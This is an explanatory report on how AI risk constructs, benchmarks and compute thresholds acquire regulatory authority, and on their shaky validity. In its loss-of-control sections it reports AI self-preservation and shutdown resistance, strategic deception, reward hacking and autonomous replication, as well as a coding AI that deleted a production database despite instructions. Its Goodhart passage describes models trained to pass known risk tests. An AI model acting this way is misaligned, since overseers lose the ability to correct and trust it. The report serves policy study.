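# How the measures used to govern AI risk gain authority, and how they can be checked, shared and revised

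## What are AI risk constructs, scores and thresholds, and why are they disputed?

AI risk measurement assigns numbers or grades to the harm an AI system might cause, so that companies and governments can act on them. Most of this work concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which have too many uses to list in advance. Developers and outside evaluators test a model on sets of tasks, and the results inform decisions about whether to release it, what safeguards to add and which legal duties apply.

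Some of the quantities are plain counts. A developer can work out how many arithmetic operations went into training a model, and the EU's AI Act presumes special risk above a set number of them. Other quantities stand for attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as a model's "deceptiveness" or "safety". Social scientists call such an attribute a *construct*, because a tester has to infer it from behaviour. The *instrument* is the procedure that turns the construct into a number, called the *score*. It includes the tasks, the scoring rule, and the person or program that marks the answers. A *threshold* is a value that triggers a duty or decision when a measure crosses it. A *proxy* is something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure, as training computation does for danger.

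### From an idea to a decision

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide measurement into four levels, adapting a scheme that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. The first level is the *background concept*, the loose collection of meanings people attach to a word. The second is the *systematised concept*, which narrows those meanings to an explicit definition and names the observable signs to look for and how to combine them. The third level is the instruments, and the fourth is the measurements, which here are scores. When a government or company acts on a score, it adds a threshold and a decision to these four levels.

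"Loss of control" is a good example of that chain because regulators already ask for assessments of it. The background concept is very broad. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, found that other industries use the phrase for a car that veers off its driver's intended path, a drone its pilot cannot command and a missing radioactive source. In writing about AI, its meaning ranges from a coding assistant ignoring an instruction to human extinction.

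Narrowing the phrase takes several decisions. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, started from a definition by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy: control fails when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. They then restricted their study to systems that come to seek power without any human intending it, and left out cases where people gradually hand decisions over. From published accounts of how such a disaster might unfold they drew eight properties to look for:

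- agency
- autonomous replication (a model copying itself elsewhere)
- goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a wrong goal that happened to work in training)
- persuasion
- reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the training signal)
- self-preservation
- situational awareness
- strategic deception

Taking the developer's point of view was also a choice. A model that refuses a user's request because its developer trained it to is under control from the developer's point of view but not from the user's.

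The people who build the tests, mostly machine-learning researchers, then decide how to measure each property. To test for self-preservation, one study in the review put 16 models into acute crises and looked for resistance to shutdown. Uuk and colleagues object that the scenarios made a harmful act the only way for the model to protect its goal, so the test may have measured problem-solving instead. It also ignored slower strategies, such as concealing abilities or gathering resources. Another team could have built a test around those strategies and also called it a test of self-preservation.

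To get a score, testers must also choose which models, prompts and conditions to sample. The developer then judges whether the risk is acceptable. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI gives companies a way to comply with the AI Act, and its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models. Under this chapter, a company may express its risk estimate as a word ("moderate", "critical"), a grid of likelihood against impact, or a probability range alongside a sum in euros. The company also sets its own thresholds, which the Code calls risk tiers. These must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The company adds a safety margin, determines whether the risk is acceptable, and proceeds only if it is. Outside evaluators normally have to test the model as well, and the EU's AI Office receives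 the company's reasoning, but the company makes the first judgement about where to set the thresholds, even though it has a commercial interest in selling the product.

Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers tend to skip the second level, going directly from background concept to instrument. Two popular tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, came with only a broad definition of a stereotype, so the hired annotators had to use their own. Annotators could disagree, for example, about whether a factually true generalisation about a group is a stereotype, and the score would combine both answers. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) go further in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, arguing that some benchmarks (standard test sets) have no stated construct at all and that their users treat the scores as self-explanatory.

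Test designers who skip the definition still choose what to count, but they make that choice in the test items and scoring code, where few people outside the field can find it. Wallach and colleagues use the example of measuring text that demeans social groups. Disabled people who read a written definition might point out that it omits text calling them "inspirational", a useful correction they could make without reading code.

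### What validity belongs to

*Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score. For example, a developer might conclude that its model can reason because the model does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. *Validation* is the work of gathering and testing the evidence for such an interpretation. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) sorts this evidence into five kinds.

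| Kind of validity | Question | Applied to the Olympiad score |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover the relevant ground? | Reasoning includes common sense, which the problems barely touch. |
| Criterion | Do scores match or predict an accepted outside standard? | High scorers should also do well on established common-sense tests. |
| Construct | Does the test measure the attribute in question, and only that? | A model that memorised solutions could score well without reasoning. |
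| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | The model might fail textbook algebra in a different format. |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the test? | Developers might chase Olympiad scores and neglect other skills. |

Construct validity is usually the hardest to show. It requires evidence that the parts of the test fit the structure of the attribute, that scores agree with other measures of the same attribute, and that scores do not track unrelated attributes. Mathematics tests for AI have had trouble meeting the last requirement. Wallach and colleagues cite research in which scores correlated with how often particular numbers occurred in the training data.

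None of these kinds of evidence shows that a test is valid for every purpose. As the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote in 1955, in a passage Salaudeen and colleagues quote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." They held that a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to things people can observe, which together form what they called a nomological network. Salaudeen and colleagues note that nobody has yet drawn up an explicit network for AI constructs. Samuel Messick later argued that the consequences of using a test are part of its validity, and he brought all the kinds of evidence together under construct validity.

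Michael Kane, another specialist in educational testing, turned this into a working procedure, *argument-based validation*. The tester first writes out every step from the score to the decision, then looks for evidence for each. For example, someone who proposes withholding a model because it resisted shutdown in a tenth of test runs is assuming that the judge marked the transcripts correctly, that other prompts of the same type would give a similar rate, that the model would behave similarly in real use, and that a rate of one in ten is bad enough to justify withholding it. Strong evidence for the first two assumptions does not support the third. The fourth needs a reason for the threshold as well as a good measurement, and Salaudeen and colleagues warn that even a perfectly measured property can lead to an invalid claim if the threshold doesn't suit its context.

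Salaudeen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score is decent evidence that a model can answer questions of that type but much weaker evidence of general reasoning that carries over to new fields, though companies have used it that way. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a version for policymakers, reduces the method to asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. It warns that officials are already making high-stakes decisions based on questionable interpretations of benchmarks.

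Not every specialist accepts this account. Denny Borsboom and colleagues hold that validity is a property of the test itself, which is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in scores. Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen object to treating all validity as construct validity. They argue that a test that reliably predicts a useful outcome can be valid for that use even if nobody can say exactly what it measures, and Salaudeen and colleagues largely agree. This position is attractive to a regulator because a test that predicts which systems will cause trouble is useful whether or not "self-preservation" is the right name for what it measures.

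There is no record of past catastrophes to check the scores against. Uuk and colleagues also had to drop criterion validity from their review because no accepted standard exists for any of the eight properties. For the gravest risks, then, a test can't be justified by how well it predicts outcomes, and the case for it has to rest largely on whether it captures the construct. The evidence for that is weak so far.

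### Facts and boundaries

People may disagree about constructs like this because they are unsure of the facts, in which case more data can help. They may also disagree about what the concept should include, often because they care about different harms, and data alone cannot settle that. A *contested construct* is one whose definition informed people dispute for either or both of these reasons.

Some disputes are factual, such as whether current models are close to replicating autonomously. Uuk and colleagues found two studies on this question that pointed in opposite directions. Longer and more realistic experiments could narrow the disagreement.

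Stix and colleagues discuss an accident in which a coding AI wiped a company's entire production database, despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The EU Code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and the accident arguably qualifies. The definition in the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment with an advisory panel from over 30 countries and international organisations, required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The company regained control easily, so the accident doesn't count under that definition. People can therefore agree on every fact of the case and still disagree about whether control was lost. Both definitions came out of long consultations with many experts, so wide consultation evidently doesn't guarantee a shared definition.

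Other definitions diverge along other lines:

- A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". Read literally, that takes in a chatbot that breaks a house rule about tone.
- *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes humans passively ceding control, the very cases that Uuk and colleagues set aside.
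- *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that much of the literature never defines control in the first place, and argues that humans could lose it through sheer disruption, without any AI gaining it.
- *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) works from the losses that developers and their executives would find unacceptable. Its list puts revenue and company reputation alongside human control over the firm's own infrastructure and code.

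If validity depends on use, definitions can reasonably differ with use too, so the differences here need not mean that anyone has made a mistake. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the Safety Report's newer wording, under which regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible", because it limits emergency planning to catastrophes. That is a sensible choice for emergency planners, but it would be a poor one for investigators who want to learn from small failures before large ones happen. Problems arise when a score based on one definition is used where another applies. For example, a regulator can infer very little about people gradually handing over decisions from a finding about power-seeking systems, even though both are called loss of control.

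Stix and colleagues tried to bridge the definitions by sorting loss-of-control events by degree. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate their economic damage. They intended to plot each scenario by severity (how many people it harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), using economic damage as the proxy for both. The top category, "strict" loss of control, covers events such as human extinction. "Bounded" loss of control covers great but containable damage, and "deviation" covers damage below about $1.4 billion.

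That line shows how a value judgement can end up looking like a measurement, because even a perfect damage estimate would not settle how much damage should count as losing control. The figure is an inflation-adjusted version of the $1 billion at which a 2011 US government risk assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. The same assessment used $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and starting from that figure would have put the boundary ten times lower. Stix and colleagues also used the same dollar estimate for both of the graph's axes, severity and persistence, so the graph cannot distinguish a brief disaster from a lasting one. The least costly of the 12 scenarios came to about $30 billion, which leaves the "deviation" category without any examples. They acknowledge that the dollar estimate is an imperfect proxy and that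 none of the boundaries is exact.

### Goodhart's law

A measure can also lose validity because people use it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials rely on it for control. *Goodhart's law* is now popularly stated as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A score may track an attribute well until rewards depend on it, after which people find ways to change the score without changing the attribute. Salaudeen and colleagues describe this in AI as "teaching to the test", where training against an instrument that misses the ability a developer cares about may improve little besides the score. On risk tests, developers often have an incentive to lower the score, and could do so by training a model to behave well in the known scenarios without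 changing what it does elsewhere. Evidence that a test was valid before a threshold took effect may therefore not hold afterwards.

### Unexamined authority

An imperfect measure becomes a concern for governance when it has *unexamined authority*, meaning that people use it to settle decisions, nobody has shown that it is valid for that use, and those it affects have no way to challenge it. Courts use drink-driving limits to settle cases, but decades of crash research support the limits and drivers can contest their readings. A dubious benchmark score in an advertisement may have no evidence of validity, but it matters little if nobody acts on it.

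The risk tiers in the EU Code clearly meet the first condition, since a company's decision to release a model depends on them. It is less clear whether they meet the second. The Code requires companies to justify their tiers, and requires evaluations to have internal validity (accurate results within the test setting), external validity and reproducibility. It does not list construct validity separately, so a company could run a careful, repeatable test and still mislabel what it measured. As for the third condition, the experts who chaired the drafting urged the European Commission to set up a rapid and reliable way for developers to contest the presumption of risk based on training computation. That would help a company that thinks the law wrongly covers its model, but someone who thinks a company has set its own tiers too high would need a different route.

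## How do numbers gain legal force before anyone has validated them?

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold became law without anyone having to show that danger begins near it. Historians and sociologists have found similar cases in engineering, medicine and public administration, and they explain them mostly by how useful the numbers are to the people who govern with them.

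### What officials gain from a number

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials rely on numbers most when they lack other people's trust. An engineer with unquestioned standing can say that a dam is worth building and be believed, but the US Army Corps of Engineers lacked that standing. Railways, power companies and rival agencies attacked its projects, and it responded with increasingly elaborate rules for counting costs and benefits. Officials who follow such rules can deny playing favourites, which is why Porter called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". They are also easy to supervise, because people can check their arithmetic without knowing anything about rivers.

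Another attraction of numbers is that a common unit lets people rank things they could not otherwise compare. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens described this in a 1998 article on *commensuration*, the conversion of unlike things into amounts of a single unit. Whatever the unit does not measure tends to drop out of the discussion.

*Sorting Things Out* (1999), by Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, traces how classification schemes such as the International Classification of Diseases spread into death certificates, hospital records and insurance forms. People who design a new form borrow the existing categories because everyone already uses them, and each borrowing makes the categories harder to revise. If the categories change, the forms have to be rewritten, and this year's records can no longer be compared with last year's.

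All of this can happen to a good measure as easily as to a bad one, so wide use is poor evidence that a measure is valid, though the process doesn't discredit it either.

### Where the compute thresholds came from

Regulators measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic on decimal numbers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report to the Commerce Department on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The order gives no reason for either figure. Both were meant to be temporary until the department could work out better technical conditions, but its proposed rule in September 2024 kept 10²⁶.

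EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ less than six weeks after the American order. They did give a justification, though a thin one. The AI Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, describe training compute as one of several relevant approximations of a model's capabilities and the threshold as an initial one. In a Q&A published that December, the Commission said that the threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, and that nobody yet understood the capabilities of such models well enough. The negotiators seem to have chosen the number to cover models they already had in mind.

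Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimate that Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023, took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The EU threshold was a fifth of that and the American threshold twice that. The American order was meant to give warning of the next generation, so a threshold above every known model suited it, while the EU wanted duties for models already in use. Both choices made some sense at the time, but neither rested on evidence that models become dangerous at the chosen threshold.

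Later rules mostly reused the American figure.

| Rule | Line | What follows from crossing it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Reports to the Commerce Department | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (agreed 2023) | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to assess and reduce it | Enforceable since August 2026 |
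| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in training costs | Safety plans, a shutdown capability and audits | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework (January 2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Export controls on model weights | The Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Public safety information and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
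| New York RAISE Act (2025) | As in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The order that introduced the 10²⁶ threshold was revoked almost two years ago, but the threshold is now in the statutes of two large states. In 2023, it determined who had to send the government a report. Fifteen months later, it determined which models a company needed permission to export. This was a much heavier burden, yet no new evidence about what happens at 10²⁶ had appeared in between.

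The revenue test spread in the same way. New York's legislature first passed a bill that used $100 million in training costs, as SB 1047 had. By the time the governor signed it in December 2025, she and the legislature had agreed to use California's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue instead. A revenue threshold has a reasonable purpose, which is to spare small firms. But a few months before SB 53 became law, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) had cautioned against generic thresholds based on a developer's size in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom had requested when he vetoed SB 1047. They cited DeepSeek, a small Chinese company that built very influential models, and the opposite problem of large, established firms that are only trying AI out. California's compute threshold solves the second problem, because firms that are only trying AI out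 don't train frontier models. But a company with little revenue and a very capable model still escapes the heavier duties.

The gap between the European and American lines is wide enough for real models to fall into. Developers usually estimate training compute as six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). About two of the six go on making a prediction and four on working out how to correct it. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

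6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Those are roughly the dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. Training such a model takes 3.6 times the compute set by the EU threshold, but only about a third of that set by the American one. The EU therefore presumes that the model poses systemic risk, while California doesn't class it as a "frontier model". To cross the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the developer would have to train the same model on nearly 42 trillion tokens.

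The EU has the lower threshold and, on most readings, the heavier duties. Different thresholds could be reasonable if the lower one carried the lighter duties.

### What training compute misses

Compute is a reasonable thing to measure. Experiments since 2020 have shown that, with a given training method, more compute produces models that predict text more accurately, and better predictors generally do better at other tasks too. Michael Kane's method is to write out each step from a score to a decision. Here, the step from compute to capability has decent support, the step from capability to danger has less, and the step from danger in general to a threshold of 10²⁵ has essentially none.

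Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, disputed even the first step in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. In one of her examples, Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, outperformed the 2023 model Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. By the six-operations formula, training Llama 3 8B took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fifth of the 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Falcon 180B.

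Better methods explain results like that. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a fixed level of language-modelling performance had been halving about every eight months. If that rate has held, abilities that took 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023 take about 4.4 × 10²³ in December 2026. Meanwhile, the compute used for the largest models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

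A fixed threshold becomes outdated in two ways. More and more models exceed it without standing out from their rivals, while models as capable as the leaders of 2023 fall below it. Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. A regulator worried about a fixed level of ability, such as enough biology to help someone make a weapon, should lower it. A regulator who wants to watch the leading models should raise it. The AI Act's definitions favour raising it, because they define "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Legislators thus defined these capabilities relative to the frontier but chose a fixed proxy for them.

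Kumar and Manning estimated how this will affect the number of models above the threshold. They expect the total compute available for AI to grow about fourfold a year, and assumed that 30 to 40% of it would be used to train models for release. They then divided that share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In April 2025, about 30 public models exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP and two exceeded 10²⁶. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP (90% interval: 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ (45 to 148).

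These are not forecasts of how many models the EU will regulate. Some models will never reach the European market, and image and video generators may not count as general-purpose. But the medians are probably too low, because the historical data cover only notable models, and companies that modify someone else's model could add to the total. Still, it is hard to doubt that the number will grow. An office set up to supervise a few dozen models would have to supervise several times as many, most of them no longer near the frontier.

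Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold. A rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would apply to a steady 14 to 16 new models a year at the median. But a developer couldn't be sure in advance whether its next model would be covered, because that would depend on what its competitors had trained by then.

Training compute also doesn't measure how many people use a model or what they use it for. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, text, image and video models need very different amounts of training compute, which makes them hard to compare on one scale. They add that developers have begun to shift compute from training to answering users' questions, and a training threshold doesn't count compute used that way.

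Regulators mostly have to take developers' compute figures on trust. Ansari found that neither the EU nor the US had an independent technical way to verify the compute that developers report or to detect training runs they leave out. A developer could also stay under a compute threshold by training a small model on a larger one's outputs, or by splitting a run among several sites. Cloud companies' billing records already show how many chips a customer used and for how long, so a partial check is feasible today, at least for developers that rent their chips. Porter's point about checking therefore holds only partly here, because developers can easily calculate the figure but so far nobody else has been doing so. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a rule can fail outright when firms decide for themselves whether it covers them, as happened with New York City's law on audits of hiring software.

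### Is it only a first filter?

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms. Lennart Heim and Koessler, who wrote the best-known defence in 2024, call compute a crude proxy and recommend using it only to decide which models deserve a closer look, with other evidence then determining which safeguards a model needs. They favour compute largely for practical reasons. A developer knows the figure before training begins, outsiders could in principle verify it, and a high threshold exempts almost all developers. Knowing the figure early matters because capabilities can be tested only once a model exists and users can be counted only after its release, when it is too late to impose duties on how the company trains it.

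Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which governs how they go about it. A ban on some uses of a model is substantive, and it needs careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that officials can revise. A duty to register a large model with the government is process regulation. A misplaced registration threshold means some company does unnecessary paperwork, while having no threshold means the government may not know that the model exists. Casper and colleagues consider the first problem practically negligible compared with the second. They also argue that ignorance about AI risks is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, since these rules produce the missing information.

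This is a good argument for registration, and it fits Biden's order well. It fits the EU's rule less well, because providers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Casper and colleagues would count much of that as process, but it requires much more than filing a form. Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) put fines under the Act at between €7.5 million or 1.5% of turnover and €35 million or 7%. For providers of general-purpose models, the maximum is lower, at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

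Under the AI Act, a model that meets the threshold gets a second look only if its provider asks for one. Providers must notify the AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold, the law firm Pinsent Masons explains, and may argue that their model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. They bear the burden of proof, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a digest of the Commission's guidelines by the law firm Orrick. If the argument fails, the model counts as a systemic-risk model from the moment it met the conditions. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. In deciding, it may consider the model's measured capabilities, its number of users and other evidence.

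These provisions make the EU figure easier to defend than a bare cut-off, because a company can challenge it and officials can depart from it. But a company that exceeds the threshold and doesn't challenge it takes on the full set of duties based on the number alone.

### Why the EU has not changed its figure

The legislators expected the threshold to become outdated. Paragraph 3 of *Article 51*, as published online by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" for it "to reflect the state of the art". The paragraph lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The Commission would do this without new legislation, through a delegated act, which is a rule it writes under powers the law gives it. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, or six if they ask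 for more time.

Pinsent Masons reads the paragraph as imposing a statutory duty to update the threshold. If so, the Commission largely controls that duty, since it judges when an update is necessary. Ansari notes that the Act has no formula for automatic adjustment.

The Commission had expert advice on how to classify general-purpose models. Between September 2024 and June 2025 its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, coordinated a pool of outside experts on the question, and in October 2025 it published six of their studies. One covers compute thresholds, and others explore alternatives, including identifying high-impact capabilities directly and using a model's reach as a criterion. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the compute threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically.

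There was also political pressure to change the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported for the news service MLex that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI scientist who warns about the technology's dangers, also supported revising it. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025. By April 2026, it had still not committed to an update, and tens of models were about to cross the threshold, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

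Critics and supporters of strict regulation both wanted a revision. Concern about appearances probably explains part of the delay. The Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law, and a higher threshold would have looked like a favour to the companies that had lobbied for it. Officials who leave a number alone also don't have to defend a new one, which is the protection Porter described. Companies had also planned around 10²⁵, and Bertuzzi describes a conflict between keeping rules current and keeping them predictable.

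Other rules had also come to depend on the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. The Commission's 2025 guidelines apply it to companies that modify someone else's model. According to Pinsent Masons, such a company takes on duties of its own if the modification uses more than a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. Anyone who changes the threshold also has to decide whether to change the cutoff for modifications.

Kumar and Manning estimate that the compute of frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, raising the EU's threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶, would have offset only 17 to 20 months of growth. It would also have brought the EU into line with the US, which would have been convenient for companies but would not have added any evidence about risk.

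The legislature could also have changed the threshold in 2026 but did not. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, amends dozens of provisions of the AI Act but none in Articles 51 to 55. The Service Desk's text of the Act, current to 27 July, still gives the threshold as 10²⁵. On 2 August the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August. Enforcement therefore began with a threshold that negotiators had chosen to fit the leading models of 2023.

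### The four-fifths rule

Compute thresholds are only three years old, but an older number from American employment law gives an idea of what can happen to them over time. Under the *four-fifths rule*, federal agencies generally treat a hiring procedure as having an adverse impact on a group if the group's pass rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. If 50% of male applicants pass, at least 40% of female applicants should too.

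The 80% figure was a compromise. In the early 1970s California's fair-employment commission asked a panel of specialists for guidance on job tests. According to Dan Biddle, a consultant who has written on the rule's history, some favoured 70% and others 90%, so they settled on 80%. Four federal agencies adopted the figure in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. Part of its appeal was that a personnel officer could apply it without a statistician.

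A simple ratio takes no account of sample size, and this leads to errors of both kinds:

| Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Ratio of rates | Under the rule | Could chance explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 (50%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 0.70 | Fails | Easily |
| 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | 4,200 of 10,000 (42%) | 0.84 | Passes | No |

If the small company had picked 17 of its 40 applicants by lottery, a gap at least this wide, in one direction or the other, would occur about 52% of the time. One more hire from group B would bring the ratio to exactly 0.80, and the company would pass. In the large company, the gap is more than 11 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), which is too large to attribute to chance. About 800 more people in group B would have been selected at group A's rate, yet the company passes the rule.

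The agencies knew about this, and their guidelines allow smaller differences to count as adverse impact when they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones not to count when they are based on small numbers. Failing the test only opens an inquiry, in which the employer can show that the procedure is related to the job and the other side can propose a less harmful alternative. In 1988 four Supreme Court justices observed that the rule had never been more than a rule of thumb for the courts.

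Most of that was lost when computer scientists adopted the rule, a process traced in *The Four-Fifths Rule Is Not Disparate Impact* (Elizabeth Anne Watkins, Michael McKenna and Jiahao Chen, 2022). Disparate impact is the legal doctrine under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because of its effects, and the four-fifths rule is one small part of it. Researchers in algorithmic fairness turned the ratio into a "disparate impact metric", as if it were the whole doctrine, and programmers built it into widely used fairness toolkits. IBM's AI Fairness 360 calculates a ratio under that name, and its online demonstration counts anything from 0.8 to 1.25 as fair. A developer who uses it to check a lending or medical model is applying a screening rule made for hiring, without the exceptions for sample size or the inquiry that was supposed to follow.

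The rule has since lost much of its legal backing. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the main agency for job discrimination, moved to close its pending complaints of that kind. The order did not itself withdraw the 1978 guidelines. It also could not repeal disparate-impact liability, which Congress wrote into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, so workers can still sue under it. The order does not affect the toolkits, where 0.8 is a default value in the code.

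## Do AI risk tests measure what their names say?

A compute threshold is based on a count of computing operations, so people argue mostly about what the count implies. Tests of a model's behaviour raise the more basic question of whether a test of "refusal" or "bias" measures refusal or bias at all. Nobody has checked most of these tests, and evidence is scarcest for tests of the most serious risks. Researchers who did check found that several well-known tests measure something else or combine unrelated behaviours into one score.

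### What test designers report

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers build tests for language models. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A small language model and then 29 expert reviewers narrowed these to 445 articles that each introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

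About 78% of the articles defined what they were testing, but the reviewers considered 48% of those definitions contested, so roughly 59% of the articles had either a contested definition or none. Slightly more than half (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark measured its target. That count is generous because it includes articles whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

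Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without them, readers can't tell a real difference from chance. If one model passes 85 questions out of 100 and another passes 80, the gap is smaller than its standard error, assuming the two results are independent.

These figures are for academic testing in general, and only 8.1% of the papers concerned alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as people intend. The sample also leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

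Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) examined 210 safety tests in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They found that 170 (81%) test only for risks that researchers already understand, typically with prompts fixed in advance, such as a list of known jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards). Another 33 search for new versions of failures that researchers expect. Five test for known machine-learning problems in a safety setting, such as the drop in performance when a system is given data unlike its training data. The remaining two look for failures nobody had anticipated.

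Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues coded, 166 (79%) report the share of answers that pass as their main result. Safety engineers usually describe a risk by how likely a failure is and how severe it would be, and a pass rate leaves out severity. If a test asks for an insult and a nerve-agent recipe, a model that provides only the insult scores 50%, and so does a model that provides only the recipe. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. One author did the coding and another reviewed it, and Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat the exact counts as indicative.

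Scores also depend on the marker, which is often another language model. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on testing AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks. Of these papers, 26 reported no measure of how far the markers agreed beyond chance. Caban picked papers to cover the main types of failure, so the share may not hold for the whole field. Some failures come before the marking. In one study Caban cites, agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline-booking tasks.

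### Do tests with the same name agree?

A valid test should agree more closely with other tests of the same attribute than with tests of different ones. Psychologists have used this check since 1959. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied a version of it to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, then dropped eight because the models scored almost alike on them or because answer-format problems distorted the scores.

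Among the capability tests, rankings on knowledge tests matched rankings on reasoning tests about as well as two reasoning tests matched each other, so the two names may not refer to separate abilities. Safety tests with the same stated subject often ranked models quite differently. This was true of pairs of refusal tests and pairs of bias tests, and some correlations were zero or negative. A developer could therefore report good or poor results on "refusal" depending on which test it chose.

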